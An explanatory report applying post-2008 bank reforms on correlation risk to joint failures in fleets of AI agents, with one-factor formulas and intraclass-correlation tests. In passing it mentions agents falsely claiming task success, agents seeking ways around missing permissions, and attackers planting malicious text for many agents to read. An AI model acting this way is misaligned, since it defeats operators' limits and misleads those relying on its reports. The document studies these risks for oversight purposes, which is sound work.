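# Post-2008 reforms against correlation model error, and their use for bounding joint failure in fleets of AI agents

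## What went wrong with correlation before 2008, and why it matters for many copies of one AI model

A bank that lends to thousands of borrowers expects some of them to default every year, and its ordinary income covers those losses. But if a large share default in the same year, the bank can be ruined. The likelihood of such a year depends heavily on correlation, which is how much losses tend to occur together. Correlation was neither weak nor stable, but many banks' risk models treated it as both before the financial crisis that began in mid-2007. Banks therefore held too little capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) to cover many losses at once. Over the following decade, regulators changed the rules so that a wrong guess about correlation would do less damage.

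Companies that run AI agents face a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it edit files, run code, send messages or move money with little human review. One company can run thousands of copies of a single model. Each copy may fail very rarely, but all of them share the model's flaws, so a situation that causes one to fail can cause many others to fail in the same hour. This raises the question of how many could fail at once. Bank supervisors have spent more than fifteen years on a closely related question.

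### How the models understated joint losses

The old trading rules relied on value-at-risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio exceeds only with a stated small probability over a stated period. Regulators asked for a ten-day VaR at the 99% level, a loss the bank should exceed in only one ten-day period out of a hundred. Banks estimated it from recent market history, typically the most recent year.

If that year was calm, the estimated correlation was low, because shares, loans and currencies mostly move for separate reasons in quiet markets. In a crisis, investors sell many things at once to raise cash, lenders pull back from everybody, and prices that used to move separately fall together. An estimate that was accurate for the calm year was therefore a bad guide to the year in which the bank would need its capital. Many models then held the correlation fixed and made no allowance for its tendency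 to rise in the conditions that produce large losses.

The error left banks short of capital by inflating their diversification credit, the reduction in estimated risk that comes from assuming separate exposures will not fail together. Suppose two trading desks each have a VaR of $100 million. If their gains and losses follow normal distributions centred on zero, with correlation c, their combined VaR is √(100² + 100² + 2c·100·100). A calm-year estimate of c = 0.2 gives $155 million, so the bank gets a credit of $45 million against the simple sum of $200 million. If the true correlation in a crisis is 0.8, the combined VaR is $190 million and the bank is $35 million short. This shortfall excludes the larger losses that each desk will make on its own in a crisis.

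The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that drafts international bank rules, reported in *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009) that trading losses at most banks had been significantly higher than the minimum capital requirements. The Committee attributed this to more than correlation error, since the existing framework, which dated from 1996, also missed the risk of defaults and downgrades on credit products, many of which were hard to sell. Correlation error made the other faults worse because it let a bank treat each one as a separate and containable problem.

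VaR has its own weakness because it shows where the worst cases begin but not how bad they get. Expected shortfall (ES) measures this by averaging the losses in a stated worst fraction of cases. Two portfolios can have the same 99% VaR but different ES if one loses ten times as much as the other in the worst 1% of cases.

The repairs came one at a time:

| Date | Reform | Weakness it addressed |
|---|---|---|
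| July 2009 | The Basel Committee adds stressed VaR, with inputs from a year of significant losses | Inputs from calm years |
| 2009 | US supervisors run a joint stress test of the largest banks, and make such tests annual from 2011 | Little testing against conditions outside recent experience |
| April 2011 | US regulators issue guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model | Models that nobody independent had challenged |
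| January 2016 | The Basel Committee adopts market-risk rules with correlation shocks, and with ES in place of VaR | Fixed correlations, and a measure blind to the far tail |
| December 2017 | The Basel Committee sets a general floor under requirements that banks compute with their own models | Unlimited trust in internal models |

### Fleets, joint failure and the common factor

A fleet is all the agent instances running at one time on the same underlying AI model. Joint failure happens when many instances in a fleet take harmful actions in the same period, either from a shared cause or because they influence one another.

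Fleets of AI agents are already large. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that "approximately 30,000 AI agents" had been working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026). These agents may have run on more than one version of Claude, so the number indicates scale rather than the exact size of a single fleet.

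Recklessness can cause joint failure even if no agent seeks power or plots against its operators. An agent that lacks a permission it needs may look for a way around the block. An agent that reads a misleading line in a shared instruction file may delete the wrong records. If the underlying model has such a tendency, every instance has it too, and the number of harmful actions depends on how many instances encounter the trigger. For example, a login service that goes down for an hour could block several thousand tasks at once.

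The outage is an example of a common factor, a condition that raises or lowers the failure probability of every instance at once. An attacker can create one, for instance by planting the same malicious text where many agents will read it, and so can a routine model update. The joint failure probability is calculated the same way whatever the source.

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem among agents inside a single organisation. They list six ways in which groups of agents fail. One is "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. Another is conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors when their operators were counting on independent second opinions. They focus on unreliability and largely leave deception aside, on the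 grounds that most organisations' trouble at the time of writing came from models that were not capable enough. They warn that agents that are each safe may not be safe together, so an operator cannot clear a fleet by testing one instance very thoroughly.

An average rate also cannot show whether failures are independent or come in bursts. Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. That comes to at least 21,000 blocked decisions in the month, or roughly 700 a day if they were evenly spread. The average would be the same if nearly all of them had occurred in one afternoon. A blocked decision is not a harmful action, and the monitor may have stopped most of the trouble.

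### A formula for failures that arrive together

Credit-risk modellers have a standard tool for this, the one-factor model. It works as follows.

We assign each instance a hidden risk variable for the period, X = √ρ·Z + √(1−ρ)·ε. Z is the common factor, which has the same value for the whole fleet, and ε is luck specific to one instance. Both follow the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so X does too. The latent correlation ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of X's variance that comes from the common factor.

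An instance fails if its X exceeds a threshold. The modeller picks the threshold so that the long-run failure probability equals the required value p. This threshold is −Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. For p = 0.1%, it is 3.09.

Now fix the common factor at some value z. Only private luck remains, and private luck is independent between instances. Each one fails with probability

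p(z) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ·z)/√(1−ρ)).

In a large fleet, private luck averages out, so the fraction of instances that fail is very close to p(z). A high z raises every instance's chance of failing. The 99.9% worst case is p(3.09), because Z exceeds 3.09 in only one period out of a thousand.

Take a fleet of 10,000 instances, each with a 0.1% chance of failing in a given period. These are illustrative round numbers and describe no actual system. The expected number of failures is 10. With a latent correlation of 0.3, the top of the fraction is −3.09 + 0.548 × 3.09, or about −1.40. Dividing by √0.7 gives −1.67, and Φ(−1.67) is about 4.74%. So in the one-in-a-thousand period 474 instances fail. The same steps with other correlations, and a direct count for the independent case, give this:

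| Latent correlation | Outcome correlation | Average failures | 99.9% worst case (VaR) | Average of the worst 0.1% (ES) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0 | 10 | about 21 | about 22 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 10 | 130 | about 170 |
| 0.3 | 0.014 | 10 | 474 | about 710 |
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 10 | 1,003 | about 1,650 |

The average is 10 in every row, but the worst case is almost fifty times larger in the bottom row than in the top row. Measuring the average failure rate, however carefully, will not show which row a fleet is in.

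A correlated fleet looks safer than an independent one most of the time. At a latent correlation of 0.3, the median period has about one failure, and the underlying failure rate is below its long-run average in roughly 82 periods out of 100. At 0.5, about seven periods in ten have no failures. Like the bank with one calm year of data, an operator who watches such a fleet for a few quiet months will probably overestimate how safe the instances are, and may also conclude that their failures are independent.

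The table's second column gives the outcome correlation, which is the correlation between the observed results (fail or no fail) of two instances. For rare failures, it is far smaller than the latent correlation. With a latent correlation of 0.3, the failure of one instance raises the chance that another given instance fails from 0.1% to about 1.5%, but the outcome correlation is only 0.014, which most people would read as practically zero. An analyst who calculates 0.014 from the logs and enters it in the formula as ρ, the latent correlation, will get a worst case of about 30 instead of 474.

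When failures are correlated, a larger fleet does little to reduce the worst case relative to the average. With 30,000 instances, the average is 30 failures. If the instances fail independently, the 99.9% worst case is about 48 failures, or 1.6 times the average, down from 2.1 times for 10,000 instances because of ordinary diversification. With a latent correlation of 0.3, the worst case is about 1,420 failures, or 47 times the average, the same multiple as for 10,000 instances.

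Banks and regulators already had the formula before the crisis, and it underlies the Basel II capital requirements for credit risk. Open Risk Manual's *ASRF model*, a reference page on the banking version, lists its main simplifications: a single common factor, normal distributions, and a large pool of similar exposures over one year. Agents running on one model are arguably more alike than any bank's borrowers, so the assumption of similar exposures may suit them better than it suited loans. The normal distribution is harder to defend. If most instances act on a model flaw as soon as they meet its trigger, failures will jump abruptly instead of following a bell curve, and the formula's result can be too low even with a sensible ρ. The formula is useful for showing how much the result depends on correlation, but the correlation itself has to be estimated separately.

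### Two Federal Reserve economists on agent fleets

In August 2026, Sriram Nagaraj of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington released *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a monograph that applies bank risk methods to AI agents. They label the work preliminary and the views as theirs alone, so it is not Federal Reserve policy. They also disclose that they used generative AI tools to produce it. They chose plausible parameter values to illustrate the effects and calibrated none of them to a real deployment. The theorems follow from stated assumptions and do not depend on those values, but the dollar figures do, so they are best read as demonstrations.

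A bank computes its expected loss on a loan as the probability of default, times the fraction lost in a default, times the amount outstanding. For a single AI agent, Nagaraj and Lee replace these with the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", meaning how much the action can reach. These three factors rise together. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of 500,000 customer-service episodes, a hostile trigger occurs in 3% of episodes and makes harmful actions more likely, harder to undo and wider in reach. Multiplying the three separate averages therefore understates the expected financial loss, giving $838 per episode when the true average is $1,775. The trigger occurs in 98% of the worst 1% of episodes.

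For fleets, they use the same one-factor construction as above, with a correlation of 0.55, and calculate how much cover each agent would need against recoverable financial losses at the 99% level. A single agent needs $2,245. With 256 independent agents, the figure drops to $153 per agent, and it approaches the expected loss of $59 as the fleet grows. With 256 agents on one base model, it levels off at $782, about five times the figure for independent agents. On these figures, independence would give each agent a diversification credit of $2,092, the reduction from $2,245 to $153. Sharing a model removes $629 of that credit, or about 30%, and adding more agents does not recover it.

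When they raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.80, none of their limits for a single episode was breached. The correlation showed up only when they added up results across the fleet. An evaluation that scores agents one episode at a time, as pre-release tests usually do, will therefore miss correlation even if every score is accurate.

They emphasise deliberate adversaries rather than recklessness, and regard such adversaries as the dominant cause of extreme losses from agents because they adapt to whatever defence is in place. For unintentional events, such as a bad update, they show that the problem reduces to a common shock that arrives at a random time. This case is more tractable because nobody is choosing the worst moment, and because some ordinary triggers, such as blocked tasks, occur often enough for an operator to count them. Logs will contain few rare triggers, though, and none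 that have yet to happen.

They also prove that if agents defer to one another more when conditions are bad, their failures become linked even if each agent runs on a different model and faces its own independent shocks. Buying models from several suppliers would not remove that link. In a fleet that runs on one model, the link adds to the correlation that the shared model already causes.

Nagaraj and Lee give no method for estimating any of these quantities from real deployments, and they call calibration the central open problem. Until someone measures the latent correlation, the worst case for the fleet of 10,000 could be anywhere from 21 failures to 1,003.

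## Measuring how strongly agents' failures move together

An operator can narrow the range between 21 and 1,003 failures by running many copies of the model in each of many different situations and checking whether the failures are concentrated in a few of them. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this as the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between situations rather than chance within them. Psychologists and medical researchers have long used the ICC to check whether repeated measurements agree. Since late 2025, several research groups have applied it, or closely related statistics, to AI agents.

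### The procedure

1. Define an episode and a failure. An episode is one instance working on one task, with fixed permissions and a fixed time limit. A failure is a specific harmful action, such as deleting records that have nothing to do with the task.
2. Choose the conditions. A condition is a setting of everything the instances share, for example a login service that is down, a misleading line in a common instruction file, or a new version of the model.
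3. Run many instances under each condition, and keep them from communicating with each other.
4. Split the variance of the outcomes into a part between conditions and a part within conditions.
5. Report the ICC with a 95% interval and the number of conditions. The interval should come from resampling whole conditions, because runs under the same condition are not separate pieces of evidence.

The tester should identify failures from system logs, since agents' own reports are unreliable. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, re-ran a benchmark's graders on agents' saved work and confirmed that agents had falsely claimed success on 17 to 55 of 97 tasks, depending on the model.

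The result also depends on how crashed runs are counted. Sediqin and colleagues dropped runs that ended because the test environment died or credit ran out. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) counted timeouts and unrecoverable errors as wrong answers. Dropping such runs makes sense for judging an agent's skill, but it would be a mistake in a test for joint failure, because an outage can make many agents fail at once.

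The ICC also depends on the mix of conditions tested. If half the tested conditions are outages but real outages are rare, the ICC won't reflect the deployment. The tester therefore has to sample conditions roughly as often as they occur in deployment, or reweight the results.

### From the intraclass correlation to the fleet

Let pᵢ be the probability of failure under condition i, and p its average across conditions. Each run scores 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so a single outcome has variance p(1−p). This variance has two parts, the variance of pᵢ across conditions and the average variance within a condition, which is the mean of pᵢ(1−pᵢ). The intraclass correlation (ICC), written r, is the variance of pᵢ divided by p(1−p). It equals the correlation between the outcomes of two instances that face the same condition.

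If a fleet of N instances spends a period under one condition, the variance of its failure count is

Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)r].

This is the sum of N variances, one per instance and each equal to p(1−p), and N(N−1) covariances, one per ordered pair of instances and each equal to r·p(1−p). In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive the same structure for benchmarks in which an agent attempts each task many times.

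In the running example, with 10,000 instances and a failure probability of 0.1%, the standard deviation is about 3 failures if failures are independent. With r = 0.01, the term in brackets is about 101 and the standard deviation rises to about 32. Dividing the number of instances by the same term gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs that would carry as much information about the average failure rate. Here it is about 99, so a correlation of only 0.01 reduces the effective sample size by about 99%.

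Because r is an outcome correlation, the analyst has to convert it to a latent correlation before using the one-factor formula. When failures are rare, almost every pair of instances has the same outcome (no failure) whether or not they share a risk, so most of the shared movement in the hidden risk variable doesn't appear in the outcomes. The matching latent correlation is the one at which two instances both fail with probability p² + r·p(1−p). In the example, this probability is 11 in a million, against one in a million under independence, and the latent correlation is about 0.26. The 99.9% worst case is then about 390 failures.

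Even the correct conversion depends on the assumed normal distribution, because r alone does not determine the worst case. Suppose one fleet has about 100 failures in one period out of ten and none in the other nine. A second fleet has about 10 independent failures in nearly every period, but once in 100,000 periods every agent fails. Both fleets average 10 failures per period and have an r of about 0.01. Testers should therefore publish the failure rate under each condition along with the ICC, so that readers can see whether one bad condition accounts for most of the ICC.

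### Why conditions matter more than runs

Suppose a tester runs a million instances on one ordinary day, when every service is up and no shared file contains an error. All the runs share the same value of the common factor. The tester learns that day's failure probability very precisely but not how it changes on other days, and so cannot estimate r from these runs.

The average can also be badly wrong. With a latent correlation of 0.3 and a long-run failure rate of 0.1%, a million runs under the median condition will produce about 110 failures, compared with 1,000 at the long-run rate. A standard confidence interval around this result would be narrow and would exclude the true rate, which is about nine times higher. The effective sample size under one condition can never exceed 1/r, so with r = 0.01 it is at most 100, however many runs the tester adds.

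Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, giving every task its own success probability. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 0.025 for the average success rate, while grouping them by task gave 0.073. On those figures, the 400 attempts estimated the average about as precisely as 47 independent ones would have.

A fixed number of runs gives a more precise estimate of average accuracy when it is spread over more conditions. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with typical variances for agent benchmarks, 100 tasks with four runs each give a 68% lower standard error than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. One run per condition is the best design for estimating the average, but measuring correlation requires repeated runs under the same condition, to separate failures due to chance from those due to a bad condition.

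Too few runs per condition will also inflate the estimated ICC unless the analyst corrects for it, because chance makes the observed failure rates vary more across conditions than the true rates do. Mustahsan and colleagues used the uncorrected variance of the observed averages, and their estimated ICC for GPT-4o on their hardest questions fell from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64. The inflation is worse for rare failures. If p = 0.1%, the true r is 0.01 and each condition gets 100 runs, chance adds as much variance as the real differences between conditions do, and the uncorrected estimate is about 0.02. The analyst can correct for this by dividing the within-condition variance by the number of runs per condition and subtracting the result from the variance of the observed rates.

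Rare failures also require much narrower intervals. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error of at most 0.03, which gives an interval of about ±0.06, narrow enough to distinguish an ICC of 0.65 from one of 0.5. In the running example, however, latent correlations from 0 to 0.5 correspond to outcome correlations from 0 to only 0.053, so an interval of ±0.06 would not narrow the worst case, which would still range from 21 to 1,003.

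Often the tester will see no fleet-wide failure. If the true failure rate were 5%, the probability of seeing none in 60 independent conditions would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So 60 clean conditions only rule out rates above roughly 5% at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean conditions, and they have to be really different, because 60 wordings of the same planted instruction are closer to one condition than to 60.

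### What repeated runs have shown so far

Nobody appears to have published this test for harmful actions, but several studies have run agents repeatedly on the same tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues used GAIA, a set of questions that need reasoning and tools, and FRAMES, which needs facts from several documents. Sediqin and colleagues used *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of long professional tasks. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) compared set-ups of the agent that differed in instructions, reasoning, self-checking, time limit and model size, using 8,640 runs on four scientific tasks.

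| Test | Conditions | Runs per condition | Share of variance between conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, GPT-4o with search | 165 questions at three levels | 64 | 0.56, 0.66 and, on the hardest level, 0.30 |
| GAIA, GPT-5 with search | The same | 64 | 0.77, 0.75 and, on the hardest level, 0.63 |
| FRAMES, eight model set-ups | 50 questions | 64 | 0.50 to 0.74 |
| *Agents' Last Exam*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87 tasks | 5 | 0.78 |
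| Scientific tasks, mainly three sizes of Qwen3.5 | 432 agent set-ups | 5 | 0.46 among genuine attempts, 0.39 among all completed runs |

Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high ICC as desirable because it means that a benchmark score reflects the task and not the luck of one run. But it also means that repeated runs tend to fail the same questions, which is a problem for an operator worried about joint failure. GPT-5 failed about 38% of the easiest GAIA questions, with an ICC of 0.77. If one run fails a question, the chance that a second run fails it too is p + r(1−p), where p is the failure rate and r is the ICC. For GPT-5 that is about 86%, so a second copy of the model is a weak safeguard against the first copy's mistakes.

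Sediqin and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same agent are far from perfectly correlated. They classed each result as a pass, a partial success or a failure. Five agents each attempted 50 tasks five times, and 18% to 46% of the tasks changed class between runs, depending on the agent. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the share was 27% to 42%.

They also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two separate campaigns with the same configuration and got different results. In one, 25% of 87 tasks changed class. In the other, which covered 50 of those tasks, 46% did. That is 23 tasks, while a random draw of 50 at the 25% rate would have given about 13. They conclude that five runs are a small sample. Another possibility, which matters for fleets, is that a difference between the campaigns as a whole, such as the state of the service or the test environment, affected many runs at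 once. Two campaigns are too few to tell which explanation is right.

A model update can act as a common factor of the same sort. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks. In banking support, the average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but the rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of these declines will be noise, since fewer than half of the changes in banking support, up or down, were statistically significant. If an operator installs such an update across a fleet, every instance gets worse at the affected tasks on the same day, and the operator can't detect this from the average alone.

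Instructions are another common factor. In the study by Wiedmann and colleagues, how much information the agent received about the task affected the score more than model size or the time allowed did. Operators usually give the same instructions to a whole fleet, so every instance lacks whatever the instructions leave out.

All these studies measure task failure, not destructive action. They count an agent as failing if it gives a wrong answer or stops to ask for help, even when it harms nothing, and as passing if it deletes a database on the way to a correct answer. Their failure rates are also hundreds of times higher than the 0.1% in the running example, so their ICCs do not transfer directly. The same latent correlation of 0.3 gives an outcome correlation of 0.19 for an event that happens half the time, but only 0.014 for one that happens once in a thousand runs. The method still applies,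 and the studies give good evidence that copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks.

### Errors across different models

The evidence suggests that using several different models instead of copies of one reduces joint failures less than an operator might hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 on another. For each pair of models, it measured how often they chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the first leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the second, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Pairs from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar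 errors, even after controlling for company and architecture, so better models may offer less diversity.

Random choice is too low a baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would tend to pick them. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. On ten benchmarks, they took each pair among 38 models, used the other 36 to estimate how strongly models tend toward the same wrong answer on each question, and measured how far the pair's shared errors exceeded that level.

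Tieman and Markou also tested whether an operator could predict which pairs of models would fail together. Their measure uses file compression. If a program can compress two models' texts much better together than separately, the texts share patterns, which may reflect similar processes behind them. They applied the measure to answers to 100 open-ended prompts and removed the effect of character frequency. On a scale where 0 is the expected level and 1 the maximum, the excess of shared errors was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. The association was modest but had the same direction on all ten benchmarks. After they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between difference in the texts and excess shared errors was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). Choosing models that write differently may therefore roughly halve the excess,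 but it does not remove it. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a system built from such models is more reliable. They also tested the models without tools, so it is unclear how far the result applies to agents.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher figure. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about world events, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three work almost as a single forecaster, which is probably too strong. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have a correlation of exactly 1 without sharing any particular misconception. The models do appear to have a common bias, since all three overestimated the chance of "yes" on average,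 but the 0.77 also reflects how unpredictable the outcomes were, which would affect any forecaster's errors.

All three studies found that models from different suppliers make many of the same mistakes, so an operator who treats them as independent will claim too much diversification credit. Like the repeated-run studies, these studies cover wrong answers and not harmful actions, so they cannot show how much credit a mixed fleet deserves.

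### Shared model, shared trigger or interaction

Failures can cluster because agents share a model and its flaws, or because many of them meet the same trigger, such as an outage, which can disrupt agents on any model. Agents that read one another's output can also pass on or reinforce a mistake. The right response depends on the cause. For example, adding a second model doesn't protect against an outage, and agents with a shared flaw can still fail together after the links between them are cut.

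Nagaraj and Lee set out the effect of interaction with a simple equation. The harm an agent causes in an episode is the sum of a common shock, its private luck, and a fraction λ of the average harm caused by the other agents. Averaging this over the fleet gives

average harm = (common shock + average private luck) / (1 − λ).

The factor 1/(1−λ) is the interaction multiplier. If λ is 0.5, a shock that would cause 10 harmful actions by itself leads to 5 more as agents respond to their peers, then 2.5 more in response to those, and so on, for a total of 20. If λ is 0.9, the total is 100.

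With a constant λ, interaction amplifies a common shock but cannot create one. If there is no shock, the agents' private luck averages out in a large fleet, which leaves the multiplier little variation to amplify. Interaction still raises the average harm, but that average barely changes from period to period. Nagaraj and Lee therefore say that anyone who calls communication between agents a systemic risk has to explain what the communication amplifies.

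Agents' failures can move together because, as described earlier, agents defer to one another more under stress. In the equation, λ rises, and this rise acts as a common factor across the whole fleet. Suppose every agent runs on a different model, and private errors alone would cause 10 harmful actions per 10,000 agents in any period. If λ is 0.2 in normal periods, the total is 12.5. If λ rises to 0.8 under stress, the total is 50, four times as many.

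Nagaraj and Lee show that dividing the fleet into groups, with agents interacting only within their own group, reduces this effect, provided the groups come under stress at different times. They acknowledge that this condition is hard to meet, since a market-wide disturbance would reach every group.

They also call the rise in deference under stress a conjecture that no experiment has tested. The nearest evidence they cite is a 2025 study in which Hansen and Lee ran language models through a classic experiment on herding, the tendency to follow the crowd against one's own information. The models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals. When instructed to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd in some of the cases where doing so was profitable. These results suggest that λ depends partly on the operator's instructions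 and may be fairly low in an untuned agent.

Records of past failures may not be enough to separate the effect of a shock from the effect of interaction between agents. Suppose the logs show 20 harmful actions during an outage. A shock that causes 20 with no interaction would produce this record, as would one that causes 10 with λ = 0.5 or 4 with λ = 0.8. The logs record only the total, so more logs of the same kind will not distinguish these cases. Nagaraj and Lee take their equation from the economist Charles Manski's 1993 work on peer effects, where this identification problem is well known, and they expect supervisors of AI fleets to encounter it.

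The order in which agents fail is only weak evidence of why they failed together. If one agent fails a minute after another, it may have copied the mistake or met the same trigger a minute later. Separating the model's effect from the trigger's is even harder in a fleet that runs on one model, because every failure involves both and the logs contain no runs of another model to compare.

Nagaraj and Lee propose a partial check. The operator calculates the fleet's risk from its individual parts, predicts the same risk from conditions anyone can observe, and compares the two. A gap suggests that the observable conditions leave something out. But the missing piece could be a shared weakness, a path of contagion, or an agent capability the operator forgot to list, and the gap does not show which.

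Experiments can do better because the tester can change one cause at a time. The tester runs the same conditions twice, once with isolated instances and once with instances that can read each other's work. If isolated instances cause 8 harmful actions on a normal day and connected ones cause 10, λ is about 0.2. If an outage raises the figures to 20 and 40, λ has risen to 0.5, which would be direct evidence for the conjecture about stress. Repeating the isolated runs with other models shows roughly how much the shared model contributes. If the other models fail under the same conditions, the trigger is probably enough by itself. This comparison will tend to understate the role of shared flaws, because different models have many flaws in common, as Kim and colleagues found.

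## Taking model inputs from a period of stress

An experiment shows how a fleet behaves under the conditions the tester chose, so a tester who chooses mild conditions will underestimate joint failure. Banks made this mistake before 2008 because they based their models on market conditions from the most recent year, which was often calm. In 2009 regulators began to require inputs from a stress period, a past interval of severe conditions.

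### Stressed value-at-risk

The Basel Committee kept ordinary VaR and added a stressed VaR. Both apply to the bank's current portfolio, at the 99% confidence level and over ten trading days. Ordinary VaR uses recent prices, while stressed VaR uses prices from a continuous 12-month period of significant financial stress relevant to the portfolio. The Committee suggested that a year containing the losses of 2007 and 2008 would suit many portfolios, but it told banks to consider other periods too and required a supervisor to approve their choice. Banks had until the end of 2011 to comply.

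Stressed VaR estimates what a bank's current positions would lose if a past year of market stress recurred, so a bank that has sold all its mortgage bonds needs no capital against them, however much it lost on them in 2008.

Using data from a stress year corrects both the VaR of each desk and the correlation between desks. In the earlier example of two trading desks, calm-year data gave each desk a VaR of $100 million and a correlation of 0.2, for a combined VaR of $155 million. Suppose that in the stress year each desk's VaR doubles to $200 million and the correlation rises to 0.8. The combined stressed VaR is then √(200² + 200² + 2 × 0.8 × 200 × 200), or about $379 million.

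The bank then adds the two charges:

capital = max(latest VaR, m × average VaR) + max(latest stressed VaR, m′ × average stressed VaR).

The averages cover the previous 60 business days. Supervisors set the multipliers m and m′, which must each be at least 3. A bank whose losses exceed its ordinary VaR too often must raise them by up to 1. In the example, the requirement rises from $465 million (3 × 155) under the old rule to about $1,603 million under the new one.

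The extra charge also makes the requirement steadier. If the crisis returns and ordinary VaR climbs to $379 million, the old requirement rises by 145%, but the combined requirement rises by only 42% because its stressed half was already high. The Committee wanted this effect because banks that need more capital in a crisis, when it is hardest to raise, tend to sell assets and cut lending, which makes the crisis worse.

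### How banks chose the year

In 2012, the European Banking Authority (EBA) issued guidelines describing two ways to choose a stress period. A bank could use judgement to identify past crises that had hit the kinds of positions it now held. Or it could use a formula to search its historical data for either the year in which its main risk factors were most volatile or the year that gave its current portfolio the highest VaR. The EBA preferred a formula, but allowed banks to use judgement first to narrow the range of periods searched.

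A bank that searches only for volatility can pick the wrong year because it ignores correlation. Suppose that in one year each of two desks has a VaR of $200 million and their results are uncorrelated, while in another year each has a VaR of $170 million and the correlation is 0.9. The bank would pick the first year because the desks are more volatile, but their combined VaR is $283 million in that year and $331 million in the second. The EBA therefore required banks that searched for volatility to show that leaving out correlations had not distorted the result.

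It also told banks to review the period at least once a year, and sooner if stressed VaR fell below ordinary VaR, since that would suggest the chosen year no longer suited the portfolio.

Some of today's positions have no price history from the crisis. If a company listed its shares after 2008, a bank could substitute the price of a similar company, but the EBA asked the bank to consider whether it was reasonable to assume that the two would move in perfect step. Prorokowski and Prorokowski (2014) interviewed ten financial firms about stressed VaR for *Compliance with Basel 2.5*. The firms complained mainly about poor market data and a lack of regulatory guidance, and none reported serious difficulty with the method itself. Most used historical simulation, which applies past price changes to the current portfolio.

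The largest US banks' stress periods differ markedly and change often, according to Risk.net's *US banks' internal stress tests vary*, but this may matter less than it seems. When 17 banks calculated the risk of identical hypothetical portfolios for the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), their results differed considerably, but the choice of stress period was one of the weaker causes. The length of the data history and the method for combining market-wide risks with company-specific ones mattered more.

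The same exercise suggests that stressed VaR raised capital mainly through larger price moves, and did less about correlation than its name implies. On the broadest portfolio, the banks' diversification credit ranged from 60% to 87%, so the risk left after diversification was between 13% and 40% of the simple sum. The median credit was about the same for stressed VaR as for ordinary VaR. If the stress data had captured a large loss of diversification, the stressed credit should have been clearly smaller. The similar credits don't show that diversification survives a crisis, because trading portfolios usually contain bets in both directions, and a higher correlation can reduce the risk of such a mix.

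### Double counting and the next crisis

Banks objected that the new rules charged them twice for the same risk. In *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book* (2012), the trade associations ISDA, GFMA, IIF and IBFed called the rules a "patchwork" of overlapping charges. The objection had merit, because when a crisis arrives, ordinary and stressed VaR describe the same conditions, and the bank in the example would hold capital against the same $379 million twice. In *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), the Basel Committee accepted that using both "may be unnecessarily duplicative" and proposed to replace them with a single stressed measure.

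A harder objection is that one past crisis is a poor guide to the next. The Committee acknowledged part of this in 2013, noting that markets do not all come under stress at the same time, so the worst year for a whole portfolio can be a calm one for some of its positions. It also noted that data from a period of stress show a hedge (a position meant to offset another's losses) failing only if similar hedges failed in the past.

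It responded by tying the stress period to the whole current portfolio and making banks repeat the search for that period as the portfolio changes. This protects against using the wrong past year but, like any method that draws its inputs from history, not against a crisis with no precedent.

### Expected shortfall from a stressed year

The single measure is expected shortfall (ES) at the 97.5% level, which is the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes. For normally distributed losses, ES is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 2.33 for 99% VaR. Switching from VaR to ES therefore makes little difference to a portfolio with roughly normal losses but raises the requirement for one with rare, very large losses. The Committee also expected ES to give more stable results that are often less sensitive to single extreme observations.

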